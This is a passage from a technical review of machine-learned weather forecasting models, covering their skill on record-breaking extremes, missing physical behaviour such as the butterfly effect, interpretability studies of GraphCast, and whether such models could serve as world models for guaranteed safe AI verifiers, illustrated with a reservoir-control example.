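Van Velthoven and colleagues examined forecasts of weather well past the old record. They measured each new record's margin in local standard deviations, so that 2 °C counts for more in a place where the hottest temperature hardly varies from year to year. The learned ensembles were WeatherNext 2, GenCast-mini (a reduced version of GenCast), and two newer models, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast. The test covered forecasts two to ten days ahead for land in 2022, on a coarse 1.5-degree grid. The main score was a form of CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond a chosen threshold.

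All four learned ensembles beat the raw IFS ensemble on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5. Their two-day forecasts scored 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. At ten days, the advantage had shrunk to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. The advantage for heat grew as the threshold was set further above the old record. At two standard deviations above it, the two-day forecasts scored 55–62% better.

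About 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage over the IFS ensemble at the old heat record came from giving less probability to records that then didn't happen. On the heat records that did occur, the two scored almost the same. The IFS ensemble was easy to beat on days without a record because it predicted heat records of two standard deviations or more about eight times too often. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but it is only weak evidence that a network can forecast heat beyond the range of its training data.

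The IFS's false alarms may also come partly from how the test was set up. The thresholds come from ERA5, which was produced with an older version of the IFS, and the current version's climate differs slightly from ERA5's. Where the current version runs warmer, it will predict more ERA5 records than occur. When scored against the operational analysis, the three models trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the IFS on heat records near the old limit, and mostly did better further out.

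Cold records give more direct evidence. When the new record beat the old one by at least two standard deviations, all four learned ensembles did better than the IFS ensemble two days ahead. WeatherNext 2's average score was about half that of the IFS ensemble (0.38 °C against 0.74 °C, where lower is better). There were 203 such values for cold and 28 for heat, though many of the cold values belong to the same cold spells.

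The gains for wind are weaker. Two days ahead, three of the four learned ensembles were 16–19% better than the IFS on wind records, while GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, at two standard deviations, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were about 5% worse than the IFS, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better.

Wind is also the weak point for learned models in tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 cyclones from several recent seasons. For about 90% of the 41 storms it could compare in 2025, the network behind WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than the IFS ensemble did. The network also placed the strongest winds more accurately, but underestimated their speed.

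The weak winds may come from the training data. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, and the learned models' storms stayed close to ERA5's in strength even after further training on operational analyses. WeatherNext Cyclones, which Alet and colleagues also trained on records of real storms, largely avoids the problem. So a network can keep reproducing a fault in its original training data after developers train it on better data, and people may notice only if they check its forecasts against another source.

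Larger ensembles include more extreme weather. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (Risser, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) used networks trained on data up to 2016 to make 7,424 forecasts from each day of what was then the hottest summer on record. Ten days ahead, 0.6% of the observed heat extremes fell outside this ensemble, compared with 5.8% for the 50 runs of the IFS. The ensemble's size would account for some of that difference, but the result shows that the networks could produce the heat of 2023 without having trained on it. On 30% of the world's land, they also produced heat beyond what the researchers could extrapolate statistically from the IFS runs. Nobody can check whether that heat was possible, because it didn't happen.

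The review by Messori and colleagues favours physics-based models for record-breaking weather, but only a handful of its 73 studies deal with records. It also excluded preprints, so it leaves out the October replies to Zhang and colleagues.

The case studies among them are more mixed than the overall verdict. In December 2022 a cold front crossed the US High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's arrival better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the learned models smoothed out its extreme temperature contrast. Schumacher and colleagues suspect that the networks had simply learned how fast such fronts usually move. If so, they predicted the arrival well because the front moved at a typical speed, and did worse on the temperature contrast because it was unusual.

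### New to one place, or new everywhere?

A record in these studies is not always new to the model, because some of the models trained on data from after the period that defines the records:

| Study | Period that defines a record | Year tested | Last year of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1979–2017 | 2018 | GraphCast: 2017 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1979–2017 | 2020 | Pangu-Weather and FuXi: 2017; GraphCast: 2019 |
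| Wessel and colleagues | 1979–2017 | 2022 | WeatherNext 2: 2021 |
| Van Velthoven and colleagues | 1979–2021 | 2022 | GenCast-mini: 2018; ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast: 2019; WeatherNext 2: 2021 |

WeatherNext 2 therefore had an easier test in the study by Wessel and colleagues. If a place broke its 1979–2017 heat record in 2019, then broke it again by a smaller margin in 2022, the study counts the second event as a record even though the training data already included hotter weather there. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this problem because the period they use to define records runs to the end of 2021. Their finding that the learned ensembles lead on heat and cold is therefore more reliable.

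The training dates also complicate the idea of a ceiling. Zhang and colleagues report that Google DeepMind fine-tuned the operational GraphCast on ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021. That period includes 2020, so the training data contained the records the model later underestimated. A lack of examples therefore cannot fully explain the underestimates. Blurring and the selection effect are more likely causes.

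Even a value that is truly new to one place may be familiar from another. On 16 April 2024, Dubai and its surroundings had about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours according to ERA5, almost twice the 33 mm maximum in the learned models' training data for the area. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that GraphCast and AIFS had predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. FuXi got the timing and place right but forecast less than the old maximum. (ECMWF's physics-based model also did well.)

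A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. Sun and colleagues call the Dubai storm a regional gray swan. The winds and the humidity had each occurred there before, but never in a combination that carried so much moisture north. The training data did contain storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, from elsewhere between 20 and 50 degrees north. They think GraphCast and AIFS learned from those storms, and call this *translocation*. They found no evidence of *extrapolation*, which would mean learning from weaker storms near Dubai to forecast a stronger one. The decisive test would have been to retrain the models without the stronger storms, but they did not do this because it takes a great deal of compute. Their evidence comes from limited further training with altered data, and from calculations of which parts of the map influence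 a forecast for Dubai.

Translocation is consistent with the hurricane experiment, in which training on storms from one ocean helped with storms in another. It also makes record-breaking heat a limited test of extrapolation, because a global model has trained on many places hotter than London. Translocation can't help with what Sun and colleagues call a global gray swan, an event stronger than any of its kind in the training data. They found that learned models do poorly even on the most extreme rainfall within that data. In the one experiment that tested hurricanes stronger than any in the training data, the model failed.

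### Warmer and colder climates

In a changed climate, every day's weather differs slightly from the training data, even if it breaks no records. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) ran AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049, with 2023 as the present-day comparison. The world was about 1.4 °C colder in 1955 than in 2023. The 2049 weather came from a detailed physics-based simulation of a climate about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023.

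All three models made skilful ten-day forecasts in all three climates. Compared with 2023, their temperature errors were somewhat larger in 1955 and about the same in 2049. Rackow and colleagues infer that the processes driving day-to-day weather change little as the climate warms. That would explain why networks trained on recent decades still work.

But the forecasts drifted back towards the climate of the training data. In the 2049 forecasts, the global temperature fell by 0.04 °C per day with AIFS and 0.07 °C with Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather also cools by 0.03 °C per day in 2023 and 1955, so the warmer climate added about 0.04 °C per day, as it did for AIFS. Over ten days, this added cooling comes to 0.4 °C, more than a quarter of the difference between the two climates. In the colder climate of 1955, the AIFS and GraphCast forecasts warmed by 0.3 °C in ten days.

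GraphCast looked stable on average in 2049 because it cooled the land and warmed the tropical oceans, and the two errors cancelled. Over land, all three models cooled most in the regions where the simulation had warmed most. They also cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, where the simulation had lost sea ice. The models had no information about sea ice and forecast the temperatures that were normal when the ice was there.

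A drift of 0.04 °C hardly matters to tomorrow's forecast, but it would matter a great deal if the model ran for months. FourCastNet behaved similarly with strong hurricanes. In both cases the network started from a state unlike its training data and moved it back towards states more like that data. The change was small for the climate but large enough to ruin the hurricane forecasts.

The result for 2049 needs some caution because no observations of that year exist. The forecasts were compared with a run of the IFS coupled to an ocean model, so the test measures how closely the networks match a physics-based simulation of a warmer world. Training on IFS analyses may also have helped AIFS and GraphCast imitate the IFS. In the first two days of the forecasts, AIFS had smaller errors in 2049 than in 2023.

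### What remains untested

Record rainfall is the largest gap in the evidence. Zhang and colleagues left rain out because ERA5's rainfall has large regional biases, and the October studies of records cover only temperature and wind. The evidence on unprecedented rain comes from single events, such as the rain in Dubai and the July 2021 storm in Henan that broke China's record for rain in an hour. According to Messori and colleagues, GraphCast located the Henan rain better than HRES did but underestimated the total more.

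Both October comparisons with the IFS ensemble on record-breaking weather also cover only 2022, when the ensemble still ran on its coarser grid. It might miss fewer records on the finer grid, and WeatherNext 3 might do better than its predecessor. In the deletion experiment, FourCastNet gave no warning of a storm stronger than any it had trained on. Neither study repeated that experiment on a learned ensemble, although Wessel and colleagues recommend such experiments. Doing so would show whether a network that forecasts a range of outcomes gives such a storm at least some probability.

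The hardest cases to test are those that have never happened, because there are no observations of them. Researchers can delete real events from the training data or simulate new ones. Wessel and colleagues suggest using large sets of climate simulations to test whether learned models can forecast extremes that have not yet occurred. Physics-based models would have to generate this simulated weather, as with the climate of 2049.

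## Have learned models absorbed the physics, and can people question or inspect them?

Accurate forecasts don't prove that a network has learned the laws behind the weather. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from cycles in their records, with no theory of gravity. The difference matters for atmospheric conditions unlike any in the records, where the laws of motion still apply but a learned pattern may not.

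### Artificial weather with a known answer

One way to look for the laws is to give a network artificial weather for which theory supplies the answer. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They started from the average atmosphere of a season, which is smoother than any real day, and held it steady by subtracting the change that the network would make to it:

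x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Here N is the network, x̄ is the average atmosphere, and f is anything the researchers add at every step, such as heat. If x starts at x̄ and f is zero, x stays there, so any change comes from a disturbance the researchers introduced.

In one test of Pangu-Weather, researchers lowered the 500 hPa surface by 100 m in one area of the North Pacific without adding the winds that normally circle such a low. In nature, air would start to flow towards the low, and the Earth's rotation would turn it to the right until it blew around the low. Pangu-Weather's forecast followed this sequence. After one hour, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 m/s. After three hours, the wind speed had doubled and the wind had begun to turn to the right. After six hours, it blew nearly parallel to the height contours. Theory also predicts that this adjustment takes several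 hours.

In a similar test with hurricanes, weak lows in the tropical Atlantic did not develop, while those more than about 5 hPa deep intensified rapidly. When Hakim and Masanam removed all the water vapour, a low that had grown quickly with the vapour present decayed instead. This is correct, since condensing vapour supplies a hurricane's energy, but Pangu-Weather has no explicit representation of condensation.

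Hakim and Masanam had expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevents it. In all four experiments it spread gradually, as it should. This is good evidence that the network learned relations that hold beyond its training data. But they judged the results mostly by resemblance to published studies and did not run a physics-based model on the same cases, so the tests show that the responses have the right form but not whether their strength is right.

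### Winds that rise too slowly

Pangu-Weather's forecasts make smaller weather features too weak. *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) compared them with ERA5 and the IFS using energy spectra, which divide a weather map into waves of different lengths and show how much energy each length contains. Pangu-Weather's forecasts had too little energy at wavelengths below about 500–700 km, although its grid points are only 28 km apart. The IFS's spectrum hardly changed as the forecast went on.

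Bonavita then checked whether wind and pressure in Pangu-Weather's forecasts were physically consistent. Away from the equator, large-scale wind is close to *geostrophic balance*, in which the force from pressure differences and the effect of the Earth's rotation cancel. The small remaining part of the wind brings air together and makes it rise, which produces cloud and rain. In Pangu-Weather's forecasts, this unbalanced part was too weak, even relative to the balanced wind, and it weakened further with time. Bonavita calculated the vertical motion from the conservation of mass, since air that converges near the ground has to go up. Over the oceans, the vertical motion was about 40% weaker than in forecasts from the IFS version behind ERA5, and about half as strong as in the operational IFS. These figures come from a few days in September 2023.

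Blurring only partly explains Pangu-Weather's loss of fine-scale energy. The mean of ECMWF's ensemble is also blurred, but after 12 to 24 hours it still had nearly as much fine-scale energy as ERA5, while Pangu-Weather had already lost a good deal. Bonavita concluded that Pangu-Weather is a tool for minimising certain forecast errors, not a general simulator of the atmosphere.

Other learned models have related faults. According to *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026), GraphCast, like Pangu-Weather, loses fine-scale energy over five to ten days, but FuXi gains too much. NeuralGCM, the hybrid that keeps the equations for large-scale flow, stays stable, and so does HRES. Messori and colleagues report that Bris, a learned model with a finer grid over one region, violated key balances in its forecast of windstorm Poly and missed the strongest winds near the storm's centre.

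### The missing butterfly effect

Errors in today's forecasts double in about a day. Much smaller errors should grow far faster, because a tiny change can alter a thunderstorm within hours, and the disturbance then spreads to larger scales. Meteorologists who study predictability reserve the name *butterfly effect* for this process. If errors of every size doubled once a day, each halving of the starting error would extend useful forecasts by another day, without limit. Because of the butterfly effect, each halving adds less time than the last, and the theoretical limit is about two weeks.

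Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that very small starting errors did not grow rapidly in Pangu-Weather. The model would therefore wrongly suggest that weather is predictable without limit. When the starting errors were as large as those in real forecasts, it broadly agreed with physics-based models.

They extended the test to five more models in 2026 (*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*). They took five slightly different starting states from ECMWF for 26 June 2021, shrank the differences to a thousandth of their usual size, and measured how far the forecasts moved apart:

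DKE = var(u) + var(v)

Difference kinetic energy (DKE) measures how much the winds differ between the five forecasts, using the variance of the eastward and northward winds. In ICON, a German physics-based model run on a 2.5 km grid, DKE grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining. Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora showed no rapid growth. GraphCast's growth came closest to ICON's, but it was noise spread across the map, unrelated to rain. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed rapid growth on graphics processors but none on ordinary processors, so the growth came from the graphics processors' arithmetic, not from simulated storms.

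After about two days, errors grew at a similar rate in all the models, including ICON. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect would dominate only if starting errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. So the fault does little harm to forecasts now, but it would mislead anyone who used these networks to work out how far ahead the weather could ever be forecast.

### Have probabilistic models repaired the faults?

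Probabilistic learned models have largely fixed the blurring. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines 50 forecasts each from GenCast, the AIFS ensemble, FourCastNet 3 and a probabilistic NeuralGCM, all started from the same June date. The three purely learned models had realistic amounts of energy at both large and small scales.

The change in that energy over time was less realistic. In theory, energy in the upper air should move on balance from small scales to large ones. In the IFS ensemble, small-scale energy fell over four and a half days, as expected. In GenCast and the AIFS ensemble it built up, perhaps because both add separate random numbers at each point of a grid. NeuralGCM got the direction right but had too little small-scale energy. This evidence is only suggestive. It comes from a single date, and Chen and colleagues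 inferred the transfer from changes in energy at each scale, which damping can also cause.

Their experiment is less informative about tiny errors. At scales of around 400 km, the purely learned ensembles started with about as much spread as the IFS, which was already too much for rapid growth. Selz and Craig tested GenCast more strictly, keeping its random numbers fixed so that only the starting states differed. Its errors grew slightly faster at first, but again as noise.

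### Less physics, better forecasts

The missing butterfly effect may even help learned models forecast well. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained networks on the Lorenz 96 system, a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and had no butterfly effect. An identical network given every variable at the shortest time step reproduced the effect's rapid error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

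The four Pangu-Weather networks follow the same pattern. Run on its own, the 24-hour network made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0, but the 1-hour network's error growth was closer to ICON's. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that networks trained on coarse data learn the average effect of small, fast processes without the errors that those processes amplify. The 1-hour network could also do worse because it takes 24 times as many steps, which gives errors more chances to accumulate. It also produces variation at scales where ERA5 has almost none, which the team treats as a warning sign.

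Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run backwards and predict yesterday's weather from today's. On ERA5, a backward network stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward counterpart. Physical equations can't be run backwards like this because friction and mixing smooth out differences as time passes, so reversing them magnifies every small error until the simulation blows up. The researchers attribute the backward skill, too, to the coarse data, which leave out most of the processes that would cause the blow-up.

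### Predicting what follows, and predicting what a change would do

If someone alters today's weather in the backward network, it will output different weather for yesterday, even though nothing done today can change yesterday's weather. The network has learned which states go together, which is enough for prediction but not for determining the effect of an action, as a safety verifier would need to do.

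A forward network can fail in the same way if something outside its inputs matters. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, for example, receive air temperature but not sea temperature. In their training data, unusually warm air over an ocean often lies above warm water, which helps to keep it warm. If a researcher warms only the air, the network can't tell that the water is still cold, and may predict that the warmth will last. Statisticians distinguish two quantities here:

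P(Y | X = x) and P(Y | do(X = x))

The probability of an outcome Y after someone observes that X has the value x can differ from its probability after someone sets X to x. The two are equal if X includes everything that influences both X and Y, but a weather network's inputs never do.

In the IFS, the height of the ground enters the equations, so a modeller can flatten the Rockies and run the program again. The equations for the wind still apply, although parameterisations tuned to the real Earth may fit less well. GraphCast also receives the height of the ground, but that map was the same in every training example. It may have learned something about mountains from differences between places, since the same functions apply everywhere on its mesh. But its training data contained no examples of how the weather in one place changes when its mountains are removed.

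Some published tests change a cause and look at the effect, as Hakim and Masanam did when they removed water vapour. They also warmed the tropics around Indonesia by 0.1 °C per day, and Pangu-Weather produced the wind pattern that theory predicts near a heat source, followed by waves that reached higher latitudes over 20 days. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) changed the starting temperatures in forecasts of the storm behind the 2017 Oroville Dam crisis in California. Warmer air can hold more moisture, and a physics-based model predicted more of it. Some learned models did too, but one, SFNO, lost the added warmth and left the moisture almost unchanged.

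ECMWF gave its learned wave model an otherwise calm ocean with isolated patches of long waves, or swell, a state far outside the training data. The model correctly carried the swell across ocean basins, but *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that the sea-ice edge became less accurate in these forecasts. The model had no sea-ice variable, so it presumably inferred the ice from the pattern of waves, which calming the sea had removed.

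Learned models had more trouble with a larger change. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, raised sea surface temperatures by 2 °C or 4 °C in simulations covering 1978 to 2024. Warmer seas should warm the land too, but some models predicted that the land would cool. The paper describes the test as strongly out-of-sample and the result as a problem for modelling climate change. So learned models can answer some "what if" questions, especially about local changes over a few days or weeks, but a good forecasting score doesn't show which ones.

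### Looking inside GraphCast

If a network's weights contained readable physics, people could check its answers to such questions by inspecting how it reached them. Research on this has begun only recently, and most of it uses *sparse autoencoders*, a technique from the study of language models. GraphCast holds 512 numbers at each node of its mesh, and a single number rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild these numbers from a small selection of *features*, each a fixed pattern across all 512. Researchers then look at where and when each feature is active.

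MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GraphCast's internal activations. It had 4,096 features, with at most 32 active at any node. One feature was active mainly where there were tropical cyclones. It scored 0.48 when compared with a map of real cyclones, where 1 is a perfect match, while the best single number inside GraphCast scored 0.01.

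To test whether GraphCast uses this feature, they turned it up or down during a forecast of Hurricane Ida. The storm strengthened or weakened accordingly and kept roughly to its path. Its wind and pressure stayed in balance except at the largest increase, 50%, when the storm grew out of control. This suggests that GraphCast represents a cyclone as a whole and not just as a patch of strong wind, although later layers may instead have corrected the altered state.

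Two other features followed the seasonal spread of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, even though GraphCast receives no data on ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers the ice from the weather, but stress that they showed only a correlation. A feature that followed the calendar would look much the same. Rackow and colleagues' forecasts for 2049 fit the calendar explanation better, since GraphCast cooled the air over the Weddell Sea as if the lost ice were still there.

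The features also vary from one autoencoder to another. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast, changing only the random starting values. Each autoencoder divided the information about cyclones among several features, but the features differed, and the best match with cyclone positions ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. Some findings did recur. For instance, in GraphCast's deeper layers, the leading feature matched a storm's position six hours later better than its present position, so the forecast seems to take shape gradually from layer to layer.

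In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) switched off a feature in GraphCast that is always active at the same mesh nodes, whatever the weather. The feature corresponds to nothing in the atmosphere, but switching it off raised the error in two-day forecasts of 500 hPa height by 19%. Switching off another feature that covered a similar area made almost no difference. An auditor who examined only the features with a physical meaning would therefore miss a part of GraphCast that its forecasts depend on.

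Gu and Last also tried to correct GraphCast's tendency to make hurricanes too weak. Turning up a feature associated with convection cut the median error in central pressure across seven storms by 51%, but only when they picked the best setting for each storm afterwards. When they chose each storm's setting using the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the unaltered forecast's 6.4 hPa. A simple statistical correction, which needs no knowledge of the network's interior, reduced the error to 2.3 hPa. The feature affects storm strength, but they don't yet understand it well enough to use it reliably.

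### What an auditor can read in a physics-based model

An auditor of the IFS can check whether its code correctly implements the equations for momentum, mass, heat and water. These equations apply to every state the program might be given, including untested ones. People can check a learned model's output against the same laws, as MacMillan and Ouellette did for Ida, but each check covers only the forecasts they run. Even the IFS follows the laws only approximately, as its mass fixer shows.

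The parameterisations are harder to audit because an auditor can read them but can't derive them from basic physics. Modellers tune them to fit observations, so an error in the treatment of clouds can hide an opposite error elsewhere. The program is also very large, and its parts affect one another at every step, so someone could understand each rule and still not know how the rules will behave together.

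To find out how accurate a weather model is, meteorologists have to run it and compare its forecasts with the weather. Nobody could have learned from the equations alone how badly the IFS forecasts hurricane winds. Readable code helps more with finding the cause of an error. Engineers can examine the grid spacing or the convection scheme, change one of them, and predict from physics what else should change.

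## What does guaranteed safe AI need from a world model, and would a weather model qualify?

A world model for guaranteed safe AI has to cover whatever could plausibly go wrong, including outcomes that its developers think unlikely. GraphCast and the IFS were designed to forecast well, which is a different task.

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam above a town, and before each storm the operator must show that the planned releases won't flood the town. The verifier needs a world model to predict how high the water will rise with those releases, and the proof can be no more reliable than that model.

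### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. In their list, a *causal model* represents what influences what, so people can use it to work out the effect of changing something.

| Level | World model | What it might be for the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the AI system and its training data | A controller that did well in tests on past storms |
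| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts water levels from the weather and the gate settings |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models scientists have written | A network that proposes many accounts of how rain becomes river flow, the published ones among them |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations for rain, run-off and river flow that hydrologists have checked line by line |
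| 4 | Models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law | A proof that the real river can't do anything the model rules out |
| 5 | None. The safety specification holds in every possible world | A proof that the gate software always finishes its calculation in time |

Level 0 has no world model, so the verifier has nothing to check the plan against and can't guarantee anything about the town. Level 5 has no world model either, but it doesn't need one because it requires the property to hold in every possible world. Some properties of software can meet that requirement, but the town's safety can't, because in some possible world the rain never stops.

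David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, also directed a research programme on these ideas at ARIA, a British government funding agency. The programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), aims for Levels 2 to 4. It requires teams of people to audit the models, because the whole certification depends on those models.

Level 1 is a borderline case. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one defender of the approach pointed out that developers could train a black-box network to predict the exact quantities used to define harm. It would then be easy to check whether the network predicts harm. But people might not trust the answer much without some mathematical guarantee about how the network learns.

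### Where GraphCast and the IFS belong

GraphCast resembles Level 1 because it is a trained simulator and nobody can read the rule that connects its inputs to its outputs. The learned ensembles belong there too. They produce probabilities, which a verifier can use, but an auditor can't find out what those probabilities are based on except by comparing them with the weather.

GraphCast only *resembles* Level 1, because it has no input for an action. The IFS has no such input either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety of learned world models, counts a model as a world model only if it predicts the consequences of actions. The missing input is easy to work around for the reservoir, because opening a gate doesn't change the rain. The operator can feed the rain forecast into a second model, of the river and the dam, that takes the gate settings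 as an input.

Most AI systems would face a harder problem. A trading system changes the prices it tries to predict, so its world model would have to separate the effect of its own trades from everything else that moves the market. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives an example from driving. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes when visibility itself gets worse or the car's sensors degrade.

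The IFS belongs higher on the scale and comes closest to Level 3, though it doesn't reach it. Its equations describe causes, and experts can read them and have argued over them for decades. Its ensemble also varies some uncertain parts of the model, so it is loosely a distribution over models, as Level 3 requires. But Level 3 also requires a full audit, and an auditor would find no justification for some of the IFS's tuned numbers except that they improved the forecasts.

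It is much further from Level 4. Write s for the real state of the atmosphere, s′ for the real state one time step later, and α(s) for the description of s on the model's grid. If T(x) is the set of states that the model allows to follow x, the model is a *sound abstraction* when

α(s′) ∈ T(α(s))

for every physically possible s. In words, whatever the real atmosphere does next must be among the things the model allows. A single run of the IFS allows exactly one next state. The real values will almost never match it to the last digit, so the IFS breaks this condition at practically every step, however good its physics.

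A sound model can be so crude that it is nearly useless, such as one that predicts only that tomorrow's wind will be between 0 and 1,000 km/h. An IFS forecast of 42 km/h is useful but not sound. NWP is explicit, and people can audit parts of it, but nobody has proved that it covers everything the physics allows, so it is not a finished example of the world model that guaranteed safe AI needs.

A physics-based simulator does have one advantage for an auditor. Wang and colleagues note that it may come with a statement of the assumptions under which it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on assumptions about its data and how well it generalises. An engineer can check whether a written assumption applies to a particular storm, but it is much harder to check whether the storm is similar enough to those in the training data. The experiment that trained FourCastNet without strong hurricanes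 showed how badly a learned model can fail when the storm is too different.

### A best guess and a conservative bound

Suppose the reservoir can hold 100 million cubic metres of water and now holds 80 million. Over the next five days, the river through the town can carry 30 million without flooding, so the operator plans to release that much. A storm is equally likely to hit or miss the hills above the dam. If it hits, 65 million will flow in, and if it misses, 15 million will.

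A network trained on squared error predicts the average inflow, 40 million. The operator calculates 80 + 40 − 30 = 90 and concludes that there is room to spare. Although the forecast is the best possible by squared error, the plan is reckless, because the storm hits half the time, bringing the total to 115 million and spilling 15 million cubic metres over the dam towards the town.

A probabilistic forecast is much better here, since the operator learns that the chance of overflow is 50%. But that probability is still a best guess. A guarantee needs an upper limit on the probability that holds even if the forecaster is somewhat wrong. If the evidence shows only that the chance of a flood is between 1% and 3%, a forecaster might reasonably say 2%, but a verifier has to use 3%.

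This is *conservative overapproximation*: the model deliberately allows for more than will really happen, so that its mistakes fall on the safe side.

Forecast scores penalize this kind of caution. In the storm example, an honest forecast gives each outcome a 50% chance, and its average CRPS is 0.25 × 50 = 12.5. A cautious forecast that raises the chance of the storm to 80% scores 0.04 × 50 = 2 if the storm hits and 0.64 × 50 = 32 if it misses. Its average of 17 is worse, although the forecast would have been safer to plan with. A team that wanted a model for a verifier would therefore train towards a different target from a team that wanted to top the scorecard.

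This affects how much the learned models' better results matter. WeatherNext 2's lead over the IFS ensemble at the old heat record, for example, came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. With fewer false alarms, a verifier would reject fewer good plans, but the plans it accepted wouldn't be any safer.

An operator also cannot get a guaranteed upper bound on rainfall by planning for an ensemble's wettest run. Even if the IFS ensemble were perfectly reliable, the real rain would exceed all 51 runs about once in 52 forecasts. Real ensembles can do far worse when it matters most, and many of the heat records of 2022 were hotter than every run had forecast.

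Water engineers have long worked with both kinds of answer. *Comparison Between Robust and Stochastic Optimisation for Long-term Reservoir Operations Under Uncertainty* (2018) derives operating rules for a dam in two ways. One generates many scenarios of what might happen, and the other plans directly against limits set by a chosen level of confidence. *A characteristic function framework for chance constraint programming* (2026) uses a best guess and a probability limit in the same controller. It manages three lakes under random rainfall and tries to keep the *expected* water levels close to a target, subject to the condition

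P(water level ≤ flood level) ≥ γ

where γ is a probability that the engineers choose. A second condition of the same form guards against drought. So the average decides which plan is most convenient, and the probabilities decide which plans the controller may consider at all. Both depend on the assumed distribution of rainfall, which is the part that a weather model would have to supply.

Some measures fall between the average and the worst case. *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2019) evaluates a stormwater pond by its average result over the worst x% of outcomes, for a chosen x. When x is 100, this is the ordinary average, and as x shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst case.

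### Nondeterminism: a set of allowed behaviours

Sometimes nobody can justify a probability at all. The modeller can then write down a set of things that might happen and say nothing about which is likelier. Computer scientists call a model of this kind *nondeterministic*. For the reservoir it might be

new volume = old volume + inflow − release, with inflow anywhere from 15 to 65

This is different from randomness. A random model would give the probability of each inflow, and a verifier could accept a plan that fails rarely enough. Here the verifier must check every inflow in the set, and one flood is enough to reject the plan. The operator's plan fails from a starting volume of 80 million but passes from 65 million, because the final volume will then be between 50 and 100 million for every inflow in the set. The operator would therefore have had to let out 15 million before the storm, which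 is more useful to know than the average.

Dalrymple wants a modelling language that can express both kinds of uncertainty together. The modeller would give probabilities where the evidence supports them and sets of possibilities where it doesn't, and the verifier would calculate the probability of harm assuming the worst possibility from each set.

Sets also let modellers leave out details without pretending to know them. If nobody can predict whether the night engineer will respond to an alarm, the model can allow both possibilities. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, says that a model of a power grid or a nuclear plant has boundaries, and whatever crosses them has to enter the model as uncertainty. She thinks engineers can also mix levels of rigour within one world model. For the reservoir, they could treat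 the water balance as nearly exact, since water is conserved, and put wide limits on the rain.

### Small risks over many decisions

An AI system that runs a dam makes one decision after another, so the operator needs to know how the risks add up. Suppose the verifier guarantees that each decision has at most a probability ε of causing a flood, whatever has happened before. The probability of getting through n decisions without a flood is then at least

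(1 − ε)^n

Dalrymple and colleagues use this formula, which shows how a small daily risk can become large over time. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, it gives about 0.37, so a system that is 99.9% safe each day could well flood the town within three years. With ε = 0.000001 and the same n, it gives about 0.999.

The words "whatever has happened before" matter because the condition in the three-lake controller applies to each lake at each time step separately, which makes 90 conditions over 30 steps. If γ were 0.99 and failures were independent, the chance of avoiding all floods would be about 0.40. Without independence, the 90 conditions alone guarantee only a 0.10 chance. The real chance would probably be higher, because the same storm tends to threaten all three lakes at once, but an operator relying on that would have to include it in the model.

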